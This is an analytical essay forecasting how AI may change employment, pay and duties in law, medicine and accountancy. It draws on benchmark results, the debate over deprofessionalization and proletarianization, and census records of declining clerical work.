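# Forecasting AI's effect on lawyers, doctors and accountants from earlier declines of white-collar occupations

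## The question, and the terms it needs

Lawyers, doctors and accountants, and people thinking of joining them, want to know how AI will change their numbers, pay and duties. AI systems can already do a good deal of their work, but that alone doesn't determine how quickly these changes will come, and direct evidence on the pace goes back only a few years. Telephone operators, bank tellers, secretaries and accounting clerks have all declined as occupations, and the records of how it happened are fairly good. Since the 1970s, sociologists have also predicted that professionals would lose their special standing, either because their knowledge would become common property (deprofessionalization) or because they would become ordinary employees (proletarianization). The question is how much a forecaster can learn from those declines and predictions.

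In *Understanding the Impact of AI on the Legal Profession*, an article for the American Bar Association's business-law magazine, Glinton (2026) sets aside whether AI will replace lawyers and asks how it is already reshaping the structure of legal work. That is a reasonable place to start, but the two questions are hard to separate, because an occupation can shrink while its structure changes, and a firm that reorganises its work usually hires a different number of people.

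### Tasks, jobs and occupations

The ILO (2007), the United Nations labour agency, defines a job in its international classification as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, for an employer or in self-employment. An occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. A task is one piece of a job, such as drafting a clause, reading a scan or reconciling an account. A profession is an occupation that controls a body of specialist knowledge, who may practise it and how its members' work is judged. That control usually rests partly on reserved work, which the law allows only licensed people to do or sign for, such as writing a prescription or giving an audit opinion.

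Radiology shows the difference between a task and a job. Reading a scan is a task. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* notes that radiologists also check their findings against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, communicate the result and sign the report. Software has been good at parts of the reading for years. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but demand for them has since reached a record high.

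It matters how much of the job the automated task takes up, and for radiologists this is disputed. Mousa's article puts interpreting images at 36.4% of their time. A reader of Works in Progress, which first published the article, objected that talking to colleagues takes only 17.8%, and that most of the remaining time goes to teaching and interventional radiology (procedures guided by imaging), which many radiologists do not do. For the radiologist most people picture, reading scans may well fill most of the day. The job has survived anyway, so the share of time alone cannot explain why.

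A better explanation is based on how hard a job's tasks are to separate. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) starts from the observation that labour markets price jobs, not single tasks. In its model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one of them or do that task by itself and leave the human the other. The outcome depends on how easily the tasks can be separated. If they are easy to separate (a weak bundle), AI takes over one task and the job narrows. Employment or earnings then fall if demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that customers buy little more of it when its price drops. If the tasks are hard to separate (a strong bundle), AI makes the worker better at the job and the worker stays. In a talk summarised by Princeton BCF, the university's finance centre, Garicano gave some reasons why a bundle might hold: the worker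 has to synchronise the tasks, knowledge from one is useful in the other, or nobody can measure the results separately.

This is a model, and it does not show which kind of bundle a tax return or a contract review is. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also shows that a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. In a law firm, that would mean the partner keeps their job while the trainee's job disappears.

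Automation can also add tasks. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, points out in Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* that software which beats a skilled radiologist on average will still make some mistakes a human would not, so the radiologist has the new task of evaluating each of its decisions. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues more generally that it is a mistake to treat a job as a checklist and cross out the tasks AI can do, because the remaining tasks may expand or new ones may appear.

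That checklist is roughly what economists compute when they measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. Exposure is useful, but it does not forecast job loss, since a highly exposed occupation may shrink, grow or stay the same size.

### Speed, pay and the movement of tasks

Three quantities recur in the evidence on every occupation: how fast it declined, what happened to pay, and where its tasks went.

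Occupational decline means a lasting fall in either the number of people in an occupation or its share of all jobs, and it matters which is meant. If an occupation stays at one million members while the economy grows from 100 million to 150 million jobs, its share falls by a third, from 1% to 0.67%, even though its headcount has not changed. The headcount matters more to workers in the occupation. The share is better for comparing periods in which the whole workforce grew at different rates.

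Headcount can also mislead because it doesn't distinguish between incumbents, the people already in an occupation when it starts to decline, and entrants, the people who would have joined it later. The separation rate is the share of an occupation's workers who leave it each year by retiring or changing occupation. If *H* is the headcount, *s* the separation rate and *E* the number of people who join in a year, next year's headcount is *H*(1 − *s*) + *E*, provided employers push nobody out.

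An occupation of 100,000 people with a separation rate of 4% needs 4,000 entrants a year to keep its size. If employers take on only 2,000, it shrinks by 2% a year and newcomers have half as many openings, though no incumbent has lost a job. If employers stop hiring altogether, the occupation halves in about 17 years, still without a dismissal. Some people who would otherwise have stayed must leave only if it shrinks by more than 4% a year. In practice the separation rate also changes, since people leave sooner when prospects look poor. A slow decline in total employment can therefore be severe for a 22-year-old while a 55-year-old barely notices it. This matters a good deal in medicine, law and accountancy, where people commit to years of training before they enter.

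Pay need not follow headcount. Expert tasks need scarce specialist knowledge, while inexpert tasks are ones most workers could do. In Gans's model, if the price of each level of expertise holds steady, a job's wage changes with its most expert task. Automating an accountant's data entry would then leave the wage roughly unchanged, but automating the hardest judgements would lower it, even if the number of accountants stayed the same.

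The third quantity is task reallocation, the movement of tasks from one occupation to machines, other occupations or customers. Someone who withdraws cash from a machine is doing part of what a teller did, and someone who files a tax return with software is doing part of what an accountant did. Displacement happens when people or an occupation lose work because a machine, or someone using one, now does it. Many tasks can move without much displacement if the occupation's workers fill their time with other work.

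### What AI systems can do in late 2026

At the end of 2026, AI systems can turn a short request into a finished professional document, and on demanding tests the best of them get everything right about one time in four or five. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 130 healthcare and finance tasks, including audit work, that would take a professional an average of 13.6 hours in healthcare and 16.6 in finance. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met every requirement in 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. In law, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, and the top system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, scores 20.8%. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) runs Harvey's test separately with different judges and rules. Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks first there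 at 27.1%, taking half an hour and costing about $10.55 per task. Strong performance in other fields does not reliably carry over to law. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model behind both names formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but Fable 5.2 scores 7.2% on Artificial Analysis' legal test.

Any forecast that uses these pass rates has to account for how strict they are. Each task has a list of requirements, and an attempt that misses one of them fails. On the two legal tests, the leading systems met 94.4% and 96.3% of the individual requirements. In *DAYJOB*, if graders accept an attempt that meets 90% of requirements, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 62.4% of the time in healthcare and 58.3% in finance. But the requirement missed under this looser standard may be the most important one. One finance task asks whether anything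 should hold up a new client's first fund reports. A share price quoted in South African cents was entered as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. A memo that got everything else right but sent the reports out would be worse than no memo.

The strict rule also means that scores can jump. Suppose a task has 50 requirements and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 97%. It completes the task 22% of the time. At 99%, it does so 61% of the time. Real errors cluster, so these figures are illustrative, but a small gain in reliability can plausibly turn a system whose work always needs correcting into one whose work usually does not. Something like this happened with basic charts at the research group Epoch AI, which now partly automates making them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the group's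 regular work, but dropped this task because a model now produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. On the remaining tasks, the best model met 65% of the standards set for human staff, which the paper describes as "still a failed task".

Any of these figures may soon be out of date because AI is improving quickly. In *DAYJOB*, Claude Opus 5 passed 8.4% of healthcare attempts and 11.3% of finance attempts, while the later Opus 5.5 passed roughly 24% of each. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional did. The best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026). Those projects are in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis,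 so for lawyers and doctors the results indicate only how fast AI is improving.

The amount of guidance matters too. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDPval*, built a test from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations and found that models' performance improved roughly linearly over time. The briefs for its published tasks average 337 words. The healthcare requests in *DAYJOB* average 49 words and leave the model to work out which of some 20 files matter. Models do worse with so little guidance, and professionals do a good part of their work that way.

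### Forecasting from past cases

Forecasters who take the inside view reason from the particulars of a case, such as what the models can do, which tasks fill a lawyer's week, and how courts and regulators might react. Those who take the outside view set most of these particulars aside at first and look at how similar cases turned out. The best-known form of the outside view is reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, traces to a study of how inaccurate demand forecasts for public works projects had been.

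Lovallo and Kahneman described the procedure in a 2003 article quoted in Jason Collins blog's *The outside view*. The forecaster identifies a class of comparable past cases, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new case at an appropriate point along it. For occupations, that would mean collecting past declines, tabulating how fast each was and what happened to pay, and deciding whether accountants are likely to resemble the fast cases or the slow ones. Lovallo and Kahneman thought choosing the class took "both art and science". Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023) reproduces Kahneman's later advice to use more than one class. If the classes give similar forecasts, the forecast is probably about right. Otherwise, the forecaster has more thinking to do.

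Some evidence suggests that disciplined comparison improves forecasts. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) had experts predict the decisions people made in eight conflict situations. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts that an administrator derived from the experts' own lists of analogies were right 46% of the time, still less than half. The figure rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. However, a conflict that ends in one decision is much simpler to predict than how an occupation will change over thirty years.

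Two difficulties are specific to occupations. The first is selection. Telephone operators and secretaries are interesting because they declined, but a forecaster can use a class made up only of declines to estimate how fast a decline goes once it begins, not how likely one is to begin. Estimating that likelihood also requires occupations that people expected to decline but that did not. The second difficulty is that clerical occupations lacked most of what makes a profession, especially reserved work. The forecaster therefore also needs the history of the professions as a second reference class, and has to explain any differences between the two.

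The evidence starts with the two sociological theories, because they propose ways a profession might lose ground. Census records then show how fast past white-collar occupations declined, company histories explain why telephone operators and bank tellers lasted as long as they did, career records show what happened to individual workers, and task records link the tasks machines took over to what happened to pay. The record of doctors, lawyers and accountants since the 1970s follows. The evidence for the inside view comes next, from trials of AI on legal, medical and accounting work and from figures on jobs, hiring and pay since 2022. The last evidence is the earlier forecasts of occupational decline, whose errors give some idea of how wide the margin around a new forecast should be.

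## What deprofessionalization and proletarianization predict

In the 1950s and 1960s, many American sociologists believed that nearly every occupation was becoming a profession. Nelson Foote made this claim about blue-collar workers in 1953. Harold Wilensky objected in 1964 that most occupations could never acquire the esoteric knowledge, long training and exclusive licences that set professions apart. Haug (1988) recalls in *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization* that his warning had little effect.

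In 1973 the sociologists Marie Haug and Martin Oppenheimer each proposed that even the established professions would lose ground. Haug's version was deprofessionalization, and Oppenheimer's was proletarianization. Both papers appeared in a volume edited by Paul Halmos, who had predicted that the professions' ethic of service would spread to the whole of society. Most of the later debate was about American doctors, so applying it to lawyers and accountants takes some care.

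### Haug's hypothesis

Haug always insisted that deprofessionalization was only a hypothesis, offered as a rival to the popular one. In 1988 she tested it for medicine by looking at doctors' monopoly of specialist knowledge, their autonomy at work, and their authority over patients. Her original definition, quoted in Light and Levine's *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* (1988), also included public belief that professionals put service first. She left that out of the test because she saw no good way to separate the ideal from the myth. Individual doctors can also break an ethical code without damaging the code itself.

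A profession's authority, autonomy and exclusive knowledge can change separately. A patient who turns up with good questions and expects answers reduces the doctor's authority, and an insurer that will pay for only four days in hospital reduces the doctor's autonomy, but nobody else acquires the doctor's knowledge in either case.

*The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) lists five causes of the decline from Haug's work. Computers make specialist knowledge easier to retrieve, for example through programs that assess symptoms. A better-educated public finds that knowledge less mysterious. Specialization makes each doctor dependent on colleagues and on outsiders such as engineers. Self-help groups and new health occupations give patients other people to ask. The rising cost of care has damaged doctors' reputation for altruism. Computers are the only new machine among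 the five causes, so a profession could lose a good deal of standing in this sense without any automation.

For *The Erosion of Professional Authority* (1976), Haug interviewed 47 people in Britain and 22 in the Soviet Union, most of them working in medicine. Doctors in both countries found educated patients more likely to argue. When Haug asked one group of Soviet doctors what would happen once every citizen had a university education, the head of the clinic laughed and answered that "then all patients will be neurotic". The sample was small, and Haug chose it by recommendation and availability, so the interviews are better evidence of what doctors thought about their patients than of how patients behaved.

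The interviews also produced evidence against the hypothesis. Doctors in both countries controlled access to non-medical benefits that patients wanted, which gave them power that did not depend on knowing more than the patient. A well-informed patient may still need a doctor's signature to get those benefits. Work reserved for licensed professionals gives them the same kind of power, and they keep it even when clients become better informed.

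Haug thought computers were the greatest threat to the professions' monopoly on knowledge. She expected it to matter less who had the knowledge in their head and more who knew how to get it out of a machine. People can enter anything they can codify into a computer, and she thought this might include what doctors learn from experience. In 1988 she was more cautious, and warned against overestimating what medical computer systems would do, because few people had access to them and so much of medicine is uncertain. On balance, she still believed people were underestimating them. Access is no longer a limit, because anyone can now ask a chatbot a medical question.

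In 1988 she concluded that considerable evidence favoured the hypothesis, but not enough to retain it "with 95 percent confidence", and that there was no evidence for rejecting it. She had once argued that technology could make the concept of a profession obsolete, but conceded that it had not yet done so. She proposed looking again in about 2009.

The 95% was a figure of speech, since nobody had a scale for measuring the erosion. Haug's final test, whether the public and sociologists would both come to see medicine as deprofessionalized, leaves a lot to judgement. If patients challenge their doctors more often but follow the advice just as much, it isn't clear whether that supports or weakens the hypothesis. Haug pointed out in 1976 that compliance differs from acceptance of authority, since a patient can accept a doctor's right to give orders and still not take the pills.

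### From craftsmen to clerks to doctors

The proletarianization thesis starts from Marx's account of how factories absorbed independent craftsmen. McKinlay and Stoeckle (1987), in *Corporatization and the social transformation of doctoring*, apply it to medicine stage by stage. At first craftsmen own their workshops and sell what they make, as doctors in solo practice do. Owners of capital then draw them into factories, or hospitals in the case of doctors, where they work for wages but still largely control their craft. Later the owners divide up the work, give parts of it to lower-paid workers and hire managers to coordinate them. Finally, machines do most of the production and unskilled workers tend them.

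Several writers had already applied this account to offices. Jonna and Foster (2014), in *Braverman and the Structure of the U.S. Working Class*, trace the idea to Lewis Corey, who wrote in 1935 that a typical large office was "nothing but a white-collar factory". C. Wright Mills argued in 1951 that office machinery and a finer division of labour were lowering the skill of white-collar work. He expected most office and sales workers, but not professionals or senior managers, to end up close to wage workers.

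Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is the best-known version of the proletarianization argument. Braverman argued that managers break skilled work into simpler pieces so that they can control it and pay less for it, which others later called deskilling. Clerks were one of his main examples. People had once counted them as part of a new middle class, but he estimated that at least three-quarters of American clerical workers earned too little to keep a family of four above subsistence. He expected many professionals to follow them.

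The number of clerks was rising quickly while Braverman was describing this decline in their working conditions. Jonna and Foster count 9.0 million American clerical workers in 1960, 13.2 million in 1970 and 19.2 million in 1990. The number then levelled off at about 20 million, which they attribute to computers and some offshoring. An occupation can therefore be proletarianized in Braverman's sense while its employment grows for decades.

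Oppenheimer applied the idea to professionals a year before Braverman's book came out. Light and Levine place him among the theorists who saw a parallel between nineteenth-century craftsmen and professionals since the mid-twentieth century. These theorists argued that expensive technology makes professionals depend on whoever can pay for it, which gives its owners a say in how professionals work. They disagreed about whether industrial technology would eventually absorb professionals' craft knowledge or leave them in control of the technical side of their work.

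The sociologist John McKinlay made the fullest case that doctors were being proletarianized, first in a 1985 paper with Joan Arches and then with John Stoeckle, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital. McKinlay and Stoeckle describe proletarianization as a process in which an occupation loses control over where its work happens, what the work consists of and how essential it is. To make the idea testable, they listed seven features of doctors' work and compared small fee-for-service practices in about 1900 with bureaucratic practices in 1986.

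| Feature | Small practice, about 1900 | Bureaucratic practice, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for entry | Students almost all white and from the upper and middle classes | Medical schools have to recruit some women and minorities |
| Content of training | The American Medical Association largely dictates it | Government and other outside interests influence it |
| Terms and content of work | General work, under the doctor's own control | Divided work, which administrators direct |
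| Objects of labour (the patients) | The doctor's own patients | Clients of the organisation, whom several specialists share |
| Tools of labour | The doctor owns or leases the equipment and hires the staff | The organisation owns the equipment and its employees operate it |
| Means of labour (the buildings) | The doctor owns or rents them | The organisation owns them |
| Pay | The doctor sets the hours and fees | Regular hours and a salary, with government setting service fees |

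McKinlay and Stoeckle conclude that doctors have lost ground on every feature, but they overstate how much the average doctor's position had changed, because they compare the most independent kind of practice in 1900 with the least independent kind in 1986. By their own figures, 47% of doctors under 36 were salaried in 1985, but only 19.4% of those over 55 were. They also cite an estimate that more than half of American doctors had some salary, but this includes part-time salaries, which Wolinsky points out were a minor addition to many doctors' practices. Their entry on criteria for admission makes sense only if the measure is strictly who decides, because admitting women and minorities did not make a doctor's job any worse.

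According to McKinlay (1988), in *Introduction*, which features an occupation loses depends on how united its members are, what stage of production its industry has reached, and how far technology can take over its tasks. AI bears most directly on the last condition, but because the others also matter, two professions with equally automatable tasks could fare quite differently if one has a strong association and the other has split into rival specialist societies. McKinlay and Stoeckle thought American medicine was splitting in this way, and they estimated that less than half of doctors still belonged to the American Medical Association.

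McKinlay and Stoeckle's explanation also depends on a surplus of doctors. The supply of American doctors rose by 36% in the 1970s while the population grew by 8%, and one projection put the surplus at 150,000 by 2000. Facing so much competition, heavy debts and high insurance premiums, young doctors would accept salaried jobs on terms set by employers. McKinlay and Stoeckle reported a projection that doctors' incomes would fall by 30% over the following decade. Salaried doctors already earned less, at $80,400 a year compared with $118,600 for self-employed doctors.

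Wolinsky cited doctors' pay as evidence against these theories. Their average income rose from $41,800 in 1970 to $119,500 in 1986, an increase even after inflation, and he found it hard to call such a well-paid group proletarian. But consumer prices rose about 2.8-fold over those 16 years, so the real gain was only roughly 1%, which fits stagnation better than either side's account.

Other critics objected to the word "proletarianization". Vicente Navarro, a Marxist, held that a proletariat consists of supervised manual workers with no control over production, which does not describe doctors. Coburn (1988), in *Canadian Medicine Dominance or Proletarianization*, adds that the concept implies moving from one class to another, so anyone who uses it needs a theory of what the classes are. Light and Levine found no evidence that specialization had deskilled doctors or lowered their pay. Doctors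 had been specializing since the turn of the century because it brought them more money, prestige and interesting work.

The thesis is also hard to test. McKinlay and Stoeckle wrote that proletarianization might be visible only to later historians, and that doctors fail to recognise it partly because of "false consciousness". Doctors' complaints about losing control would therefore support the thesis, but a lack of complaints could be explained as false consciousness. The seven features are much easier to test, since a researcher can check who owns the equipment or sets the fees without asking doctors how they feel.

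### Freidson's replies

Eliot Freidson, an American sociologist, argued in 1970 that medicine's distinguishing mark was its dominance over everyone else who worked in health care. Nurses and technicians might have long training and strong ethics, but they took orders from doctors. As Wolinsky explains the theory, society grants a profession this position by law once the public believes that the profession is skilled and will police itself. Freidson called this professional dominance. The term refers to the profession as a body, and nearly all of his replies depend on that.

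He argued, against Haug, that the knowledge gap does not close. Laypeople and competitors learn some of what a profession knows, but the profession keeps acquiring new knowledge. He also thought computers would not change this, because members of a profession decide what to store and only they can interpret what comes out. "With a continual knowledge gap, potentially universal access to stored data is meaningless," he wrote in 1984.

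Much of that reply was reasonable for the systems Freidson had in mind, which held whatever experts had put in them, but it is weaker for current AI. Developers train large models on huge amounts of published text without asking a profession's permission, and the models can explain their answers in ordinary language. Freidson's conclusion could survive, because professionals still judge whether an answer is right in a difficult case and the law still reserves some decisions for them. But it would then rest on licensing and judgement, and much less on control of what the machine contains.

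Light and Levine raised a different objection in 1988. They argued that even if a few doctors help write the programs, the programs turn professional skill into explicit rules that outsiders can use to evaluate every other doctor. They were already citing research on computer systems that diagnosed more accurately than the average specialist. Stoeckle, drawing on his own experience of practice, similarly wrote in *Reflections on Modern Doctoring* (1988) that information systems that monitor a doctor's work also make it more standardized and prescribed.

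Freidson replied to McKinlay that salaried doctors do take orders, but from other doctors. He accepted that review was becoming more formal and hierarchies taller, and that ordinary practitioners were losing the most. In his view, this divided the profession into doctors who set the standards and manage the organisations and doctors who follow the rules, but did not weaken its position overall.

McKinlay and Stoeckle replied that a doctor who becomes a full-time administrator will protect the organisation's finances before the profession's privileges. They cited a survey in which most doctors did not believe their medical directors represented the medical staff. They also complained that Freidson was defending a picture of medicine from the 1960s with no more evidence than his critics had.

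Freidson had taken the point about loyalty seriously. *Theories at the Crossroads* (Hafferty 1988) reports that he allowed that ordinary doctors might one day stop seeing the administrators as real doctors, and that such a deep split would threaten the profession itself. Under Wolinsky's fairly strict test, this has happened only if administrators, as a class, have given up medical practice completely and permanently. Hafferty wanted researchers to check such things directly, for example by finding out how many of the people who build and interpret medical databases are doctors and what they do there. The same study would be worth doing for the AI systems that hospitals and law firms now buy.

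Hafferty also noticed that the three sides agreed on most of the facts. All accepted that regulation and competition were increasing, that patients were more assertive, and that individual doctors had less autonomy. Much of their disagreement arose because Haug and McKinlay mostly described what was happening to practitioners, while Freidson kept answering that the profession as a whole remained in charge. Evidence about practitioners therefore could not settle the dispute.

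Which level matters depends on who wants the forecast. A bar association could take comfort from Freidson, because lawyers might still control who practises law and what counts as good work, but that would be much less comfort to a junior lawyer who spends the day checking AI drafts against a partner's template. *Proletarianization of Professional Employees and Underemployment of General Intellect* (Livingstone, 2019) separates professionals with no managerial role from those who employ others, manage or work for themselves, because studies that lump them together hide what is happening to the employees. In a law firm, the partner and the associate hold the same licence, but the partner may profit from the arrangement that narrows the associate's work.

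### Competition for tasks, and the Susskinds' prediction

Both theories mention rival occupations, but mostly as one pressure among many. Haug wrote in 1976 that midwives, nurse-clinicians and physician's assistants were taking over work that doctors used to do, and she quoted a medical educator who expected assistants to be removing appendixes by 1980. McKinlay and Stoeckle reported that nurses in about 21 states could prescribe a wide range of drugs, and that pharmacists in Florida could prescribe for minor ailments.

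The sociologist Andrew Abbott put this competition at the centre of *The System of Professions* (1988). In his account, a profession holds its tasks through what he called jurisdiction, a recognised claim to diagnose a type of problem, reason about it and treat it. It has to defend that claim in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. The claims interlock, so when one profession loses or neglects a task, another can take it over. New technology destroys some tasks and creates others, which reopens the question of who should do them. Professions compete mainly through abstract knowledge, which allows members to redefine a new problem as one of theirs. *The Computing Profession in the Era of Virtual Organising* (van Dael and Metselaar) similarly describes the rise of computing specialists in the Netherlands as a competition for tasks.

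Abbott's theory doesn't predict a single direction of change. If software takes over bookkeeping, accountants may move into advising on its results, but management consultants may take that work first, or clients may interpret the results themselves. Forecasters therefore have to consider who else could credibly claim each task, which exposure scores don't measure.

Richard Susskind, who writes on law and technology, and his son Daniel, an economist, made a much stronger prediction in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). They described one future in which professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently, and another in which increasingly capable systems take over more of that work, and laypeople or less qualified staff use them to get results that once needed a professional. The Susskinds expected both to run side by side for some time, but thought the second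 would prevail in the long run and gradually dismantle the traditional professions. They saw professional privilege as a bargain in which society grants exclusive rights because it has no better way to get expert help. If technology provides a better way, the case for the bargain weakens.

This is close to Haug's earlier idea that computers could make the concept of a profession obsolete, but the Susskinds also drew conclusions about jobs. They expected new roles for people who design and maintain the systems, but did not expect these roles to last indefinitely or to employ everyone the systems displaced. They describe a process of breaking professional work into tasks and finding the cheapest good way to do each one. This works best on the weak bundles in Garicano, Li and Wu's model, whose tasks are easy to separate. It should be slower where tasks are hard to separate or the law requires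 a licensed person to sign.

### What each view implies for jobs and pay

Neither Haug's hypothesis nor the proletarianization thesis predicts that an occupation will shrink. Haug's three measures concern a profession's relation to knowledge, employers and clients, and a profession could lose ground on all three while its membership doubled. McKinlay and Stoeckle counted a growing supply of doctors among the causes of the profession's decline. They noted that hospitals can depend less on doctors by delegating tasks to cheaper staff, which could indirectly shrink the profession, but they did not forecast that it would. A rise or fall in the number of lawyers between 2026 and 2036 would therefore not test either theory.

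This also means that a forecaster can't read Haug's or McKinlay's predictions as early forecasts of displacement. Later versions of the two theories became more alike, but they can't be read that way either. *The End of the Golden Age of Doctoring* (McKinlay and Marceau, 2002) gives eight reasons for doctors' decline, including bureaucratic employment, the information revolution and competition from other health workers.

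The table compares the five views. "Implied" means that the prediction follows from the argument, although the theorist did not make it outright.

| View | Headcount | Pay | Employment status | Control of work | Who does the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprofessionalization (Haug) | No prediction | Lower, as the monopoly weakens (implied) | More work in large organisations | Professionals share it with clients, payers and reviewers | Professionals, with more help from computers, other occupations and clients |
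| Proletarianization (Oppenheimer, McKinlay and Stoeckle) | No prediction, but a surplus of professionals speeds the process | Falls | Salaried employees | Owners and managers | Cheaper workers, and eventually machines |
| Professional dominance (Freidson) | No prediction | A wider gap between ranks (implied) | More work in large organisations | Stays in the profession, but passes to its upper ranks | Professionals and the occupations they supervise |
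| Competition for tasks (Abbott) | Rises or falls with the tasks a profession wins or loses (implied) | Depends on how well it defends its best-paid tasks (implied) | No prediction | Whichever occupation holds the claim to the task | Tasks move between occupations |
| Dismantling of the professions (the Susskinds) | Fewer traditional professionals in the long run | Falls for work that systems can do (implied) | New roles outside traditional practice | Providers of the systems, or their users if access is open | Machines, less qualified staff and clients |

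## Census records: how fast white-collar occupations have shrunk

Neither Haug nor McKinlay forecast how many professionals there would be, so a forecaster who wants to know how fast an occupation can shrink has to look at occupations that have already shrunk. The census is the longest record for the United States. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, combined census returns from 1880 to 2000 with later data from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, to extend the series to April 2024.

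### Measuring change since 1880

Single occupations are hard to follow for that long. *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, a post in Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that there were no software engineers in 1880 and that there are no canalmen or hucksters now. The three economists therefore sorted jobs into 20 broad groups, such as sales, farming, and office and administrative support, and calculated each group's share of all employment.

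They call their measure of change churn. For each group, they take the difference between its share at the start and end of a decade, ignore whether it rose or fell, and add up the differences:

churn = Σ |*s*₁ − *s*₀|

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are a group's share at the start and end. Sales jobs fell from 10.8% of employment in 2012 to 9.1% in 2022, which adds 1.7 points. Business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. Every point that one group loses turns up in another, so half the total is the smallest share of the workforce that would have to be in a different group for the new pattern to hold.

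This measure misses changes within an occupational group. If a firm closes its typing pool and hires the same number of general clerks, churn is zero, even though the typists may have lost their jobs. A low figure is therefore good evidence that the broad mix of jobs was stable, but much weaker evidence that individual occupations were.

### The calm of 1990 to 2017, and what came after

Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970. Farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points, transport's fell from 15% to 8% as cars displaced railways, and clerical and professional work grew quickly. Occupations also changed more from 1880 to 1900 than in any decade of the computer era, but the 1890 figures are missing, so this compares two decades with one. Churn was lowest from 1990 to 2017, when personal computers and the internet spread through offices.

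*False Alarmism*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, found a similar result with a different calculation. It added the jobs gained in growing occupations to those lost in shrinking ones, as a percentage of all jobs at the start of each decade. This figure exceeded 50% in the two decades after 1850 and was about 10% in the 15 years to 2015. Both studies use the same census files, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, but it suggests that the recent calm doesn't depend on Deming and colleagues' 20 groups.

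Occupational churn seems to have risen around 2019. It was lower between 2010 and 2019 than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but higher between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s. Employment shares have more time to change over 12 years than over ten, which accounts for a little of the difference. Most of the increase must still have come in about three years, which included the pandemic. Deming and colleagues leave open whether the higher churn will last.

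Technology seems to explain some of the recent change. Retail sales jobs held steady at about 7.5% of employment from 2003 to 2013, then fell to 5.7% by 2023. Deming and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence of disruption by AI, since online shops use predictive models to set prices, recommend products and stock warehouses. But online shopping's share of retail sales more than doubled after 2015, which would have reduced shop staffing even without these models. The series ends in spring 2024, too early to capture much of the effect of chatbots, let alone of systems that can draft a whole audit memo.

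Professional and managerial jobs, the broad group that includes lawyers and doctors, grew throughout the record, from less than 10% of employment in 1880 to about 45% in 2024. The long declines were all in other groups. Of the work that declined, office clerks' work most resembles professional work.

### The rise and fall of office work

Office work grew for about a century before it declined, and much of that growth came from the typewriter. Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* reports that a clerk writing by hand managed about 30 words a minute. Shorthand writers could pass 100, but only people who knew shorthand could read the result. A good typist could work at a similar speed and produce pages anyone could read, with carbon copies. Remington sold about 100,000 of the first commercially successful typewriter between 1874 and 1891, and by 1930 the big manufacturers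 had sold millions more.

As documents became cheaper, businesses wanted many more of them, and each typewriter still needed a typist, so typists and secretaries grew from less than 0.5% of employment in 1900 to 3% in 1950. The number of clerks who kept accounts, filed papers and ran office machines also grew. Office and administrative support work peaked at 12.7% of American jobs in 1980.

The personal computer then reversed the trend. People could correct a document without retyping it, search files without a filing clerk and send copies for almost nothing. By 2022 the share was down to 6.8%, and secretaries had about the same share of jobs as in 1920. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* notes that staff in many organisations now prepare their own documents, and that managers do tasks their secretaries used to do. A good part of the decline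 therefore came from tasks moving to better-paid people, who could type and schedule quickly enough with software that a secretary was no longer worth the cost.

Office machines increased clerical employment for eighty years before a new kind of office machine reduced it. A forecaster in 1975 who extrapolated from the typewriter would have been badly wrong. Similarly, the fact that earlier software did not reduce the number of professionals does not guarantee that AI won't.

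### How fast is that?

To compare declines of different lengths, it helps to turn each into an annual rate:

*g* = ln(*E*₁ / *E*₀) / *T*

Here *E*₀ is the size of the occupation at the start, *E*₁ its size at the end, *T* the number of years between them and ln the natural logarithm. The rate *g* is the constant yearly rate that would have taken the occupation from *E*₀ to *E*₁. For the office share, *g* = ln(6.8 / 12.7) / 42, or about −1.5% a year. An occupation shrinking at that rate halves in ln 2 / 0.015, or about 46 years, which is longer than most careers.

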